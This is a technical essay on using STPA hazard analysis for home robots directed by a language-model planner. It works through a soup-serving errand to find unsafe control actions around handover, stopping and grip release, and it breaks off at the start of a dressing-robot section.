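# STPA for home robots directed by a language model: finding unsafe control actions

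## How STPA works and what a language-model planner changes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and the usual guide is the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018). The people they thank for comments work at Ford, Boeing, Embraer and the US Air Force, among other places, which suggests that the method developed in the automotive, aviation and defense industries.

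Analysts using STPA map the commands that people and components in a system give one another, then look for circumstances in which each command would do harm, including when nothing has broken. This suits a home robot that takes spoken instructions, because each handover between the person's request and the robot's movement is a command. A person asks for something, a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) breaks the request into steps, and other software turns each step into movement.

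### Accidents in which nothing fails

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The older assumption is that accidents result from a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way under pressure, and fragments hit someone. Engineers who use this model try to break the chain, with a better alloy or an extra barrier. In STAMP, accidents can still happen this way, but safety is a matter of control. Something has to keep the system within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whether or not a part has failed.

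Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. It detected touchdown through very sensitive sensors in the legs, which also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Those signals were expected, but nobody had written them into the software requirements. The programmers had also started the software early to even out the processor load, and it shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson calls such events component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents. She adds that software can be perfectly reliable, doing the same thing every time, and still be unsafe because its requirements were wrong.

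Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe a thought experiment based on an ordinary household hazard. Someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing, and so correctly pass a check for collisions with the pitcher, but still drag the pitcher to the floor and break it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes a similar point about trained models, which may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

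### FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and SHARD

Four other methods come up repeatedly in work on assistive robots.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail and what would follow, and they often estimate how likely each failure is.

In fault tree analysis, engineers start with one unwanted event and trace it back, through AND and OR branches, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they know how often each basic failure happens, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

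In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to a design and considers what would happen if a flow or pressure deviated in that way. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) develop a family of HAZOP methods for the ethical hazards of assistive robots.

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) adapts HAZOP to the information that flows between the parts of a computer-based system. It has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) redefines them for robots. For example, "commission" covers a robot that starts to move without a valid trigger.

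FMEA and fault trees are both component-based methods. Engineers work forward from a part in FMEA and back from an accident in a fault tree, but in both they explain the harm chiefly by failures of parts. Leveson and Thomas argue that such methods describe the whole system accurately only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops among them, and interact in ways that analysts can study two parts at a time. A robot that checks the result of each action before choosing the next violates the feedback condition by design. Teams that use HAZOP or SHARD look for deviations instead of failures, which broadens the search, but Leveson and Thomas still count HAZOP among the methods that treat accidents as chains of events.

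### The four steps

An automatic garage door is enough to show how an STPA proceeds.

Analysts first agree with the people concerned on the losses, which are outcomes those people will not accept. This example needs only one loss, that a person is injured (L-1). The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the door, the hazard is that the moving door presses on a person or lifts one (H-1). "Motor failure" is a cause rather than a hazard, and naming causes this early narrows the search. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. Analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the moving door must not press on or lift a person.

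The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which arrows point down for commands and up for feedback. The householder, who has a remote control, is at the top, the electronic opener is in the middle, and the door is at the bottom. Every controller in the diagram has a control algorithm, the rule by which it selects commands, and a process model, its representation of the thing it controls. The householder's process model is a set of beliefs, while the opener's is a few stored values, such as "door closing" and "doorway clear". A downward arrow means only that a command can be sent; the command may not arrive, and the receiver may not obey it. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller that can give a command but gets no feedback to show when the command is safe.

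In the third step, the analysts check each command for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four types, and the opener's command to raise the door can be any of them.

| Type of unsafe control action | The opener's Raise command |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The opener does not give Raise when the closing door is resting on a person [H-1] |
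| Given | The opener gives Raise while a child is holding on to the door handle [H-1] |
| Mistimed (too early, too late, out of order) | The opener gives Raise several seconds after the closing door has met a person [H-1] |
| Wrong duration (stopped too soon, applied too long) | The opener stops Raise before the door has cleared the person underneath [H-1] |

A well-formed entry has five parts. In the second row, the opener is the controller, "gives" is the type, Raise is the control action, the child on the handle is the context, and H-1 is the link to a hazard. The context is the most important part because it specifies when the action is unsafe. Raise is almost always harmless, and nobody would have built it in if it were always dangerous. Leveson and Thomas say the context must describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "When the opener wrongly registers an empty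 doorway" is a cause, so it belongs in the next step. An existing safeguard is not a reason to remove an entry, because in the worst case the safeguard does not work.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. A command of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction counts as a form of the second type. The proof covers only the types, so analysts can fill every column of the table and still overlook one of the many contexts in a home.

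Analysts who use SHARD look for departures from an intended service. Four of its guide words, omission, commission, early and late, correspond to STPA's first three types, and the fifth, value, corresponds to a command of the wrong strength. But none of the five plainly covers the case where a householder presses the remote and the door goes up with a child on the handle, because the opener has delivered the intended service, on time and for a valid trigger.

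The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each hazard could come about. STPA considers broken parts at this step, as one cause among several. A controller might issue a UCA because it has failed physically, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller has sent it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. The process model can be wrong if feedback is false, arrives late or never, or was never designed in, or if the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. For example, the opener might lower the door on a child standing just beyond the light beam that guards the doorway. In other scenarios, the controller gives a safe command that is not carried out properly, as when the opener gives Raise but the spring has snapped.

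### A home robot with three controllers

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, describes how a language model can select among the skills a robot is able to execute, which are named actions such as grasping or handing over an object. Controllers then compute motor commands from the selected action and from feedback. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, identifies this kind of hierarchy as the dominant pattern in robotics. The analyst therefore has three levels of controller to consider, which are the person who gives the instructions, the language model and the controllers that compute motor commands.

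| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it gets | Its process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Requests, corrections, "stop" | What the robot says and visibly does | Beliefs about what the robot can do and is doing |
| Planner (the language model) | Skills, each with an object, place or person | Reports from skills, camera input, the user's words | Whatever the model has registered about the task and the home |
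| Low-level controller | Motion and force | Joint positions, contact forces, touch | Estimates of position, weight and grip |

Most robots have a stop button or stop word that lets the user bypass the planner and act on the motors directly. If the planner isn't notified of a stop, its process model is wrong from that moment, and it may choose its next skill as if the interrupted movement had finished. The STAMP/STPA analysis of loss of control identifies errors of timing and duration as particularly hard to handle, because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds. For example, a user who sees a bad handover coming may have less than a second to say so.

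Stopping is also a control action, and it can be unsafe. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a robot that correctly abandons a prohibited task but drops the bottle it was holding. Tsai and colleagues conclude that abandoning a task does not undo what the robot has already done. The STPA table therefore needs a separate row for "stop", with what the robot is holding as part of the context.

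Some robots combine the planner and the low-level controller in a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements directly. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, expect these unified models to become the standard for general-purpose robots, so the two surveys disagree about which design prevails. In a layered robot, the planner calls a skill with a command that someone can log, inspect and block. A unified model has no separate command to examine, so an analyst can see only the user's instruction and the final movement.

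### What the planner changes

The planner's commands are open-ended. Negri (2026), in the slides for *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, criticises classical machine-safety standards for assuming that behaviour is fully specified at design time. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to conventional hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which experts work through a fixed list of functions. A robot that acts on free-form instructions has no such list. *ARGOS* also names STPA among the manual methods that safety engineers have traditionally relied on.

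The objection only partly applies to STPA. Analysts begin by listing losses and hazards, and those lists stay short and stable however many things people ask for. They can also treat a skill as one command with blanks to fill in ("hand over [object] to [person]") instead of listing every errand, much as Leveson and Thomas start with an aircraft's "climb" command and leave the individual levers for later. Chen and colleagues do have a point about contexts, which remain the problem. Analysts still have to think of situations such as a toddler nearby, a wet floor or a guest who cannot see well, and of the order in which a planner might combine its skills. Some planners write program code instead of choosing from a menu of skills, which makes even the list of commands open-ended.

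Nobody can read the planner's process model directly, which is also a change. In Leveson and Thomas's running example, an aircraft's automatic brake, the process model fits in a small table that records whether the aircraft has landed, whether it is skidding, and whether the crew has rejected the take-off. A sensor or switch supplies each entry. A language model has no such table. Its information about the kitchen is partly in the text and images it has just received and partly in learned parameters that have no labels. It may output "the cup is now in the gripper", but an analyst cannot assume that the next command depends on that sentence. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, describes the same difficulty more generally: the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for a trained neural network.

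Three of the four ways a process model can go wrong involve false, late or missing feedback, and analysts can still check for these without inspecting the language model. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup. If the skill reports only that the gripper has closed, the planner cannot distinguish an attempted grasp from a successful one. It may then assume that the command worked, which Leveson and Thomas list as a common flaw in control algorithms. An analyst can identify this scenario from the wiring alone. One remedy is to keep a separate task record that counts a step as done only after a sensor has confirmed it. In the fourth case, the planner receives correct feedback but misreads it. Inspection cannot rule this out, so analysts have to test for it.

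The same request can also produce different plans. Li and colleagues write the behaviour of a vision-language-action model as

π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l),

a probability distribution over the next action a_t, given everything the robot has observed up to time t (o_≤t), the instruction l, and the model's learned parameters θ. A language-model planner has the same form, with skills in place of movements. Designers can have the model always take its most probable output, and this removes the element of chance. It does not remove the dependence on o and l. A cup in a slightly different place or a request in slightly different words may still lead to a different sequence.

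This variation is a bigger problem for a fault tree than for an STPA. A fault tree needs a failure rate for each event, and a planner whose behaviour changes with the scene and the phrasing has no single rate. Identifying UCAs doesn't require probabilities. An analyst records one if the planner could call a skill in a context where it would do harm. The variation does make it harder to show later that a constraint holds, because twenty safe runs of one request are weak evidence that the next will be safe. This is a reason to enforce some constraints below the planner, for instance with a limit on grip force that applies whatever the plan.

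### How far published work reaches

Searches of preprint archives, PubMed and the open web up to early December 2026 found no published STPA covering the user, a language-model planner and a low-level controller together in a home robot. Existing work covers parts of that arrangement.

The analyses closest to a home setting focus on people's actions. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) used STPA for the actions of the person getting dressed and a variant of SHARD for the robot. Stefanakos and colleagues divided the work in much the same way for a robot that supports patients during breast imaging. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) applies STPA to the mistakes a recovering patient might make when a robot hands over medicine. None of these robots uses a language model to choose its next step. Negri's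 slides apply STPA to a robot with AI in its control loop, but it is an autonomous mobile robot at Amazon, and Negri labels the framework as still in development.

Other work applies STPA to AI systems in general. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) used it on several case studies to produce guidance for AI developers, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the most advanced models. One hazard in the 2026 paper is that a model's safeguards do not match its actual capabilities, which concerns deployment policy rather than how a robot handles objects.

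*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies a different kind of hazard analysis to the planner's input. Before the robot plans anything, a language model examines each command using a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. It fills in a twelve-cell matrix of three levels (task, environment, user) by four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational, consequential). The matrix handles spoken household requests as they arrive, which no published STPA does. But it sorts hazards only by where they arise and what kind they are, and doesn't cover who gave which command, when, or for how long.

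Anyone repeating the search should expect some false matches. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, for example, involves STPA, a language model and a robot, but the language model helps carry out the analysis and does not command the robot.

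## A worked analysis: a home robot heats soup and serves it

A resident tells a home robot, "Heat the soup and bring it to Mum." Mum is in bed and has a weak grip. The errand takes a few minutes and puts hot liquid, a hob and a moving arm close to someone who cannot easily get out of the way. The robot and the analysis below are invented and simpler than any real product, but they are accompanied by real experiments that help show whether a given step could plausibly go wrong.

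The robot has wheels, one arm with a gripper and a wrist force sensor, a camera and a microphone. The hob takes commands over the home network. The soup is in a pan on the hob, and a bowl stands on the counter. When all goes well, the planner turns the hob on, later turns it off, and has the robot grasp the pan and pour the soup. Pouring ends when the robot puts the pan back on the hob. The robot then grasps the bowl, drives to the bedroom and hands it to Mum. The resident has gone ahead to help her sit up.

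### Losses and hazards

The analysis considers three losses for this errand: injury to a person (L-1), damage to the home or its contents (L-2), and help not given (L-3). L-3 is included because without it, a robot that never moved would pass the analysis.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Scalding liquid is where it can spill on a person | L-1 | SC-1: Scalding liquid must stay where it cannot spill on a person |
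| H-2: A heat source is on and unsupervised | L-1, L-2 | SC-2: A heat source must have supervision whenever it is on |
| H-3: The robot exerts excessive force on a person | L-1 | SC-3: The robot must keep its force on a person below a harmful level |
| H-4: A person is without support that she needs | L-1, L-3 | SC-4: A person who depends on the robot must get the support she needs |

Leveson and Thomas exclude any state that the system has to enter to do its job, which is why "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard. The soup has to reach Mum, so "hot soup near Mum" would not be a hazard either. H-1 therefore covers a bowl that is tilted, slipping or loosely held above the bed, but not a level bowl in a firm grip or on a steady table.

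According to the firefighters' union IAFF, liquid at 140°F (60°C) causes a serious burn in five seconds or less. IAFF also says that people usually serve hot drinks at 160 to 180°F (71 to 82°C), hot enough for a spill to cause burns that need skin grafts, and that at 120°F (49°C) a full-thickness burn takes an average of five minutes in adults. Soup is still warm enough to eat at 120°F, so letting it cool to that temperature in the kitchen would deal with most of H-1 before the robot set off. But STPA works with the worst case, so the analysis has to assume the soup is still hot. Mum is also at higher risk from a spill. *Scald Prevention Safety Tips*, from the US fire-safety association NFPA, lists older adults and people with disabilities among those especially at risk.

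A constraint can also cover what must happen after a hazard occurs. IAFF notes that getting hot liquid off the skin immediately may make the burn less severe, and someone lying under a wet blanket may not manage that alone. This gives a fifth constraint, SC-5: if scalding liquid spills on a person, help must reach her at once. The robot has no command for calling help, so the analyst has found a gap before drawing a diagram.

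For H-3, the analysts need to define "excessive". They could start from ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which takes account of the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. The revised standard had reached the approval phase by June 2026.

H-4 is easy to underrate because nothing dramatic happens. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* includes a scripted scenario in which a robot reaches a person who is facing away, gets no answer, and eventually leaves. The person might be asleep, in which case leaving is polite, or might have lost consciousness.

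### The control structure

The errand uses 14 control actions. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback.

```
RESIDENT (user)
  ↓ instruct, confirm, correct
  ↓ stop  (bypasses the planner)
  ↑ the robot's speech; whatever the resident can see

PLANNER (language model)
  ↓ navigate, grasp, pour, hand over, abort skill
  ↓ set hob  (goes directly to the hob)
  ↑ "finished" or "failed" at the end of each skill
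  ↑ camera images, transcribed speech, the hob's power setting

LOW-LEVEL CONTROLLER
  ↓ move arm, drive base, release grip, protective stop
  ↑ joint positions, wheel speeds, force at the wrist,
    distance to the nearest obstacle

ARM, GRIPPER AND WHEELS, in contact with the bowl and with Mum
```

The resident gives the "stop" command by pressing a button or saying "stop". The low-level controller triggers a protective stop by itself, for example when the force at the wrist passes a limit. The planner uses "abort skill" to end a skill before it has finished.

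Mum gives no commands in this diagram. The microphone may pick up her speech, but she mainly affects the robot physically, by touching the bowl, which the wrist sensor registers as a force. An analyst could reasonably add her as a controller, since the robot is there to serve her. She is not one here because the robot in this example has one registered user, who gives the orders.

Leveson and Thomas suggest checking the feedback by assigning each controller its responsibilities, working out what information it would need to meet them, and then looking for a signal that provides that information.

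| Responsibility | Information needed | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Resident: step in when a handover goes wrong | When the grip is about to open | The sight of the arm, which gives no warning |
| Planner: serve soup that will not scald | The temperature of the soup | The hob's power setting |
| Planner: serve in a way that suits the person | Mum's weak grip | Her name |
| Low-level controller: let go only when the bowl is secure | What is carrying the bowl's weight | The force at the wrist |
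| Low-level controller: halt without causing harm | What the gripper holds and who is underneath | Joint positions and the distance to an obstacle |

Every row has a gap, even though every sensor works. A thermometer would close the temperature gap. The gap about Mum's grip is odder, because the resident knows about it and would mention it to a new carer, but may not think to tell a robot that already has her name. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* has a place for such facts in its user profile, which can include a person's mobility constraints, but somebody has to fill in the profile and keep it current.

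### Unsafe control actions

The table covers seven of the 14 control actions. Each cell gives the context in which that type of control action is unsafe. The three numbered entries are analyzed further.

| Control action | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident: confirm | Mum is sitting up and waiting to eat [H-4] | Mum is asleep or lying flat [H-1] | Too early: Mum has not yet sat up [H-1] | No hazard: momentary command |
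| Resident: stop | The arm is pressing on Mum [H-3] | The bowl is tilted above Mum [H-1] | Too late: the grip has begun to open [H-1] | Ended too soon: Mum's hand is still between the arm and the bed rail [H-3] |
| Planner: set hob | "Off" withheld: the robot is leaving an empty kitchen [H-2] | "On" given: nobody will be in the kitchen [H-2] | "Off" too late: the robot is already in the bedroom [H-2] | No hazard: momentary command |
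| Planner: hand over | Mum needs the meal and nobody else can bring it to her [H-4] | Mum cannot hold the weight of a full bowl [H-1] | Too early: Mum is still shifting up the pillows [H-1] | No hazard: momentary command |
| Planner: abort skill | UCA-1: The robot is holding out the bowl and Mum is not ready to take it [H-1] | Mum and the robot each carry part of the bowl's weight [H-1] | Too late: the grip has begun to open [H-1] | No hazard: momentary command |
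| Low-level controller: release grip | Mum has hold of the bowl and is tugging at it [H-1] | UCA-2: Mum is touching the bowl but not carrying its weight [H-1] | Too late: Mum has given up and is letting go [H-1] | Stopped too soon: one finger of the gripper is still under the rim [H-1] |
| Low-level controller: protective stop | The arm is pressing on Mum [H-3] | UCA-3: The bowl is tilted above Mum [H-1] | Too late: the arm has pinned Mum's hand [H-3] | Applied too long: Mum is stuck behind the arm and cannot reach her meal [H-4] |

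The four "no hazard" cells are all in the last column, because a command that takes effect instantly cannot last too long. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to check such cells again, and the same danger may belong elsewhere in the table. For example, a hob can stay on too long, but "set hob" sends a single setting, so the problem appears as an "off" command that the planner does not send or sends late.

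"Set hob" also has a parameter, so the analyst has to consider settings that are too high or too low. High heat just before serving makes the soup scalding [H-1]. Too little heat leaves it cold, which matters only if Mum won't eat it.

Some dangers don't fit the hazard list. Suppose the planner turns the hob on while a tea towel is lying across it. This could start a fire, but H-2 covers only an unsupervised heat source, and the resident is standing there. Leveson and Thomas treat a dangerous action that matches no hazard as a sign that the list may be incomplete. The analyst would either widen H-2 or add a hazard for a heat source touching something flammable.

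Stop, abort skill and protective stop can each lead to a hazard both when withheld and when given, so halting whenever in doubt would not make this errand safe. The resident's "stop" is dangerous in the same context as the automatic one, even though the resident has a good reason to press the button.

The entries for "confirm" can reflect a badly timed question from the robot as much as user error. If the robot asks "Shall I bring it now?" from the kitchen, the resident may say yes while Mum is still lying flat, because they expect the robot to take a minute to arrive. A planner that treats this answer as permission to hand over the bowl is acting on old information. Asking at the bedside would get a more useful answer.

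### "Wait" joins the queue

UCA-1: The planner does not give "abort skill" while the robot is holding out the bowl and Mum is not ready to take it [H-1].

In the loss scenario, the robot has reached the bed and started to hand over the bowl. Mum slides down her pillows. The resident, who has both hands under Mum's shoulders, says "Wait." The microphone picks up the word and the speech software transcribes it correctly. The planner's software adds it to a list of requests, which the planner reads whenever a skill ends. Suppose the resident speaks six seconds into the handover and the grip opens at eight seconds, dropping the bowl. The skill finishes at ten seconds, so the planner reads "wait" two seconds after the bowl has fallen.

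The resident did not know that the robot processes "wait" and "stop" through different paths. To people, the two words mean nearly the same thing in this situation, and "wait" is more polite. The planner had no way to connect the resident's "wait" to the skill in progress, and no report of how far that skill had got. The low-level controller received no signal that anyone had objected.

Some planners work like this. In *CIRRA*, Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) studied how household robots handle a new instruction when they are already busy. They describe SayCan, an influential planner from 2022, as having no emergency handling because it plans instructions separately and carries them out in order of arrival. They also tested three methods that revise the plan when a new instruction arrives. A humanoid robot worked at two tables, and the new instruction came at a different point in each trial.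 The best of the three methods interrupted the current skill at the correct moment only 51.6% of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues' own method did so every time in 125 trials, not counting those in which the robot failed to grasp an object. It gives each skill one of three labels. The robot can interrupt an "immediate" skill at any time and a "safe point" skill only at its next stable stage. It cannot interrupt an "uninterruptible" skill, which keeps an object in a precarious position throughout, such as putting a ball into a can held in the robot's other hand.

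These labels would not necessarily prevent UCA-1. Handing over a bowl of soup keeps an object in a precarious position, so a designer could reasonably label it "uninterruptible". The robot would then finish the handover before responding to "wait", and the study's measure would count this as interrupting at the correct moment. The label accounts for the danger of stopping but not the danger of carrying on, which is the concern in UCA-1. It would help to divide the handover into shorter stages, with a safe stopping point just before the grip opens, when the bowl is level and the fingers are closed.

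Their text-based benchmark doesn't test this case either. In twelve of its 120 episodes the robot must stop what it is doing, but each time it must then do another job, such as turning off the tap of an overflowing bath, rather than just wait.

*ExpressMM* (2026) describes an earlier service robot, CoBot, whose users chose whether to cancel the active task, insert a new one to run immediately or schedule one for later. When users give spoken instructions in their own words, the planner has to infer which option they mean. "Wait" is none of these, since the resident still wants Mum to have the soup.

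Other designs don't leave the word in a queue. In *MotorMind* (2026), a monitor watches the scene while the robot acts, and its stop alert requests that the running batch of actions be cancelled. The robot then looks again before it continues. The system in *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) stops talking at once when someone says "stop" or the robot's name, but it ignores other interruptions if the robot has less than two seconds of speech left. That rule is sensible in conversation, but in a handover "wait" matters most in the last two seconds before the grip opens.

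The first constraint, C-1, is the reverse of UCA-1. The planner must give "abort skill" whenever the robot is holding out the bowl and the person is not ready to take it. The loss scenario adds a more specific requirement. If anyone nearby speaks while the robot is handing something over, the robot must hold its arm still, with the bowl level and the grip closed, before the planner works out what the words meant. The robot will sometimes pause unnecessarily for a few seconds because of a remark to someone else or a voice on the television.

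### A light touch counts as a firm hold

UCA-2: The low-level controller gives "release grip" while Mum is touching the bowl but not carrying its weight [H-1].

Suppose the bowl and soup together have a mass of 600 grams and weigh about 5.9 newtons. Mum reaches up and rests her fingers on the rim. The wrist sensor registers a force of just over 1 newton, roughly the weight of 100 grams. Under the low-level controller's rule, a force above 1 newton means the person has taken the object, so the controller opens the grip. The sensor is accurate and the rule runs as programmed.

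Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, tested this rule against two others. Twelve blindfolded participants each took ten objects from a robot arm under each rule, for 120 handovers per rule. Three experts judged from video whether the person had a firm grasp at the moment of release. The 1-newton rule succeeded in 67.5% of handovers and often failed because the robot let go almost immediately after first contact.

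Under another rule, the robot waited until the person had taken most of the object's weight, and 65% of handovers succeeded. The robot dropped some light objects by releasing them too early and did not release some heavy ones, even after several attempts. For the soup, this rule would require Mum to lift with a force of about 4.7 newtons, or 80% of the weight. She may never manage that, and the robot would then keep hold of her meal [H-4].

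The difficulty is that a light touch and a firm grasp can produce the same reading when the robot moves in only one direction. Li, Shao and Hsu therefore developed a method that moves the object slightly up and down. A hand that is gripping the object resists both ways, while fingers resting against it resist only one. The robot fits a simple model to the forces,

f = w₁·max(u, 0) − w₂·max(−u, 0) + noise,

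where u is the robot's intended vertical speed, f is the vertical force from the person's hand, and w₁ and w₂ describe how that force responds to upward and downward movement. The robot lets go only when the model indicates, at a 99% confidence level, that the hand can support half the object's weight and can also push with 0.5 newtons in either direction. This method succeeded in 97.5% of handovers, which means that three out of 120 failed.

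The probing method is clearly the best of the three, but it would not establish that the robot can safely release the bowl to Mum. She might support half the bowl's weight, about 2.9 newtons, for a second and drop the bowl five seconds later, and the experts judged only the moment of release. The study used rigid objects, and the probing movements could aim up to 2 centimetres above or below the gripper's position, which might spill soup from an open bowl. Participants' opinions are not a reliable guide either, because they rated the 1-newton rule as slightly easier to use and less work than the probing method, although it succeeded far less often.

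Some robots also let go after a set time, which is worse for someone like Mum. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025), the gripper opened when a person pulled with at least 3 newtons. It also opened if the pull stayed below that for 10 seconds after the robot asked the person to take the object. If a weak person in bed doesn't pull, the robot should keep holding the object.

A context table makes the problem clearer by listing combinations of the relevant conditions and showing whether giving or withholding the command in each one leads to a hazard. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) describes the technique. The table for this example assumes that the soup is scalding and the bowl is above the bed.

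| What carries the bowl's weight | Release given | Release withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper alone | H-1: the bowl falls | No hazard while the bowl stays level |
| The gripper and Mum's hands | H-1: her grip may give way | H-1: she may tug and tip the bowl |
| A steady bed table | No hazard | H-4: she cannot get at her meal |

Once Mum and the gripper are both holding the bowl, releasing it and keeping hold of it are both hazardous. No rule for opening the gripper can fix that, however good the sensor is, because the planner had already chosen to hand the bowl to someone who could not hold it. Neither the planner nor the low-level controller had a record of Mum's weak grip, and the controller could not determine from one force reading who was carrying the weight. The resident knew about Mum's grip but didn't know that the robot needed to be told.

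The safe option is to put the bowl on a bed table, but the planner cannot choose it because none of its six commands puts a bowl down there. An FMEA would probably not reveal this, since it covers the ways parts can fail, and a missing command is not a part.

Constraint C-2, derived from UCA-2, is that the low-level controller must not release a bowl above a person until something other than the gripper is securely carrying its full weight. Given the scenario, the planner also needs a "put down" skill and must use it for anyone whose profile records a weak grip or has no information about grip. Testing is needed to determine whether a language model would do this reliably.

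### A protective stop freezes a tilted bowl

UCA-3: The low-level controller gives "protective stop" while the bowl is tilted above Mum [H-1].

This time Mum reaches for the bowl before the robot has finished moving. She catches the near edge and pulls it down, tipping the bowl towards her. The wrist sensor registers a force above its limit, and the low-level controller triggers a protective stop, which locks all the joints. The arm had been correcting the tilt, but now it holds the bowl at an angle while the soup runs over the edge. Mum can't push the locked arm away, and the resident's stop button can't help because the arm has already stopped.

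*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) summarises the categories of stop in the machine-safety standards. In the strictest, every joint brakes as fast as possible, and the arm may leave its planned path. Robots use this stop when they exceed a safety limit, as this one has just done. The least strict is a controlled stop that leaves the motors powered. The difference may hardly matter when a robot is holding a cardboard box, but here the abrupt stop could throw soup out of the bowl, and an arm whose motors have lost power cannot level the bowl again.

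In factories too, a stationary machine is not always safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a humanoid's safe state as standing still and balanced, because a humanoid that loses power collapses. After any stop, the robot stays still until an operator deals with the cause and acknowledges the stop at a control panel. In the bedroom, the same rule could keep the arm over Mum until the resident found the reset button [H-4].

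Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a company's draft proposal for governing autonomous robots, distinguish withdrawing a robot's authority to act from physically stopping it. When a robot exceeds a force limit, it goes through what they call a safe transition. They relate this to Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, which calls for a stop procedure that halts a system in a safe state. For the soup robot, the bowl would have to be level and the robot could not be pressing on Mum. A general rule can't specify this state, because it depends on what the robot is holding.

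The low-level controller could calculate the tilt of the bowl from the robot's joint positions, but it had no information that the bowl held hot liquid or that the nearest obstacle was a person. The planner had both facts, from the instruction and the camera, but its "hand over" command included only the positions of the bowl and the hand. The planner also received no signal about the stop until the skill reported "failed". The resident could see everything but had no command for levelling the bowl.

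Under constraint C-3, the low-level controller must not give "protective stop" while a bowl of scalding liquid is tilted above a person. The scenario also requires the planner to send handling instructions, such as "hot" and "keep level", with each object.

### Two constraints that contradict each other

C-3 conflicts with another entry in the table, which requires the low-level controller to give a protective stop when the arm is pressing on Mum. In the scenario above, the arm is pressing on her while the bowl is tilted.

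Petzold and von Hanxleden translate constraints into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, and this makes the conflict exact. G means "at every moment", X means "at the next moment", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Let p stand for "the arm is pressing too hard on Mum", t for "the bowl is tilted above her" and s for "the controller gives a protective stop". C-3 becomes

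G(t → ¬s).

The other constraint takes more thought. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that a rule against withholding a command can mean that the controller must give it at least once while the context lasts. A stop at the end of ten seconds of pressing would satisfy that. Their formula for commands that come too late is stricter and requires the stop at the first moment of pressing:

(p → s) ∧ G(¬p → X(p → s)).

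If the pressing begins while the bowl is tilted, C-3 forbids s and this formula requires it, so no program can satisfy both. Petzold and von Hanxleden also have a method for generating a controller's behaviour from such formulas, but it assumes that the analysts have already removed any contradictions.

One way to do that is to split the protective stop into two commands. The first would make the arm stop pushing and level the bowl under power, and the second would lock the joints once the bowl was level. The first command would then need its own row in the table, since levelling the bowl could push the gripper into Mum's face.

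Alternatively, cooler soup or a locking lid would keep a tilted bowl from scalding her, and the arm could then stop immediately. Either would also make the other two scenarios much less dangerous and would cost far less than new control software. But somebody has to remember the lid, and someone with a weak grip may not be able to take it off, so the robot would still need the safer stop and the "put down" skill.

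## A dressing robot: what STPA found in the user's actions

In the soup errand, one person gave the orders and another received the help. When a robot dresses someone, the same person tells the robot when to start and has the garment moved over their body. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues analysed this task for Baxter, a two-armed robot, as part of the I-DRESS project. The project aimed to help both people with disabilities and healthcare workers who have to put on protective clothing such as surgical gowns.

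In the scenario, the user agrees aloud to be dressed. The robot finds the jacket or gown, grasps it and positions it for the user to get into. The user confirms aloud at the end. The robot follows a fixed flowchart, which assumes that the user keeps to the expected sequence.

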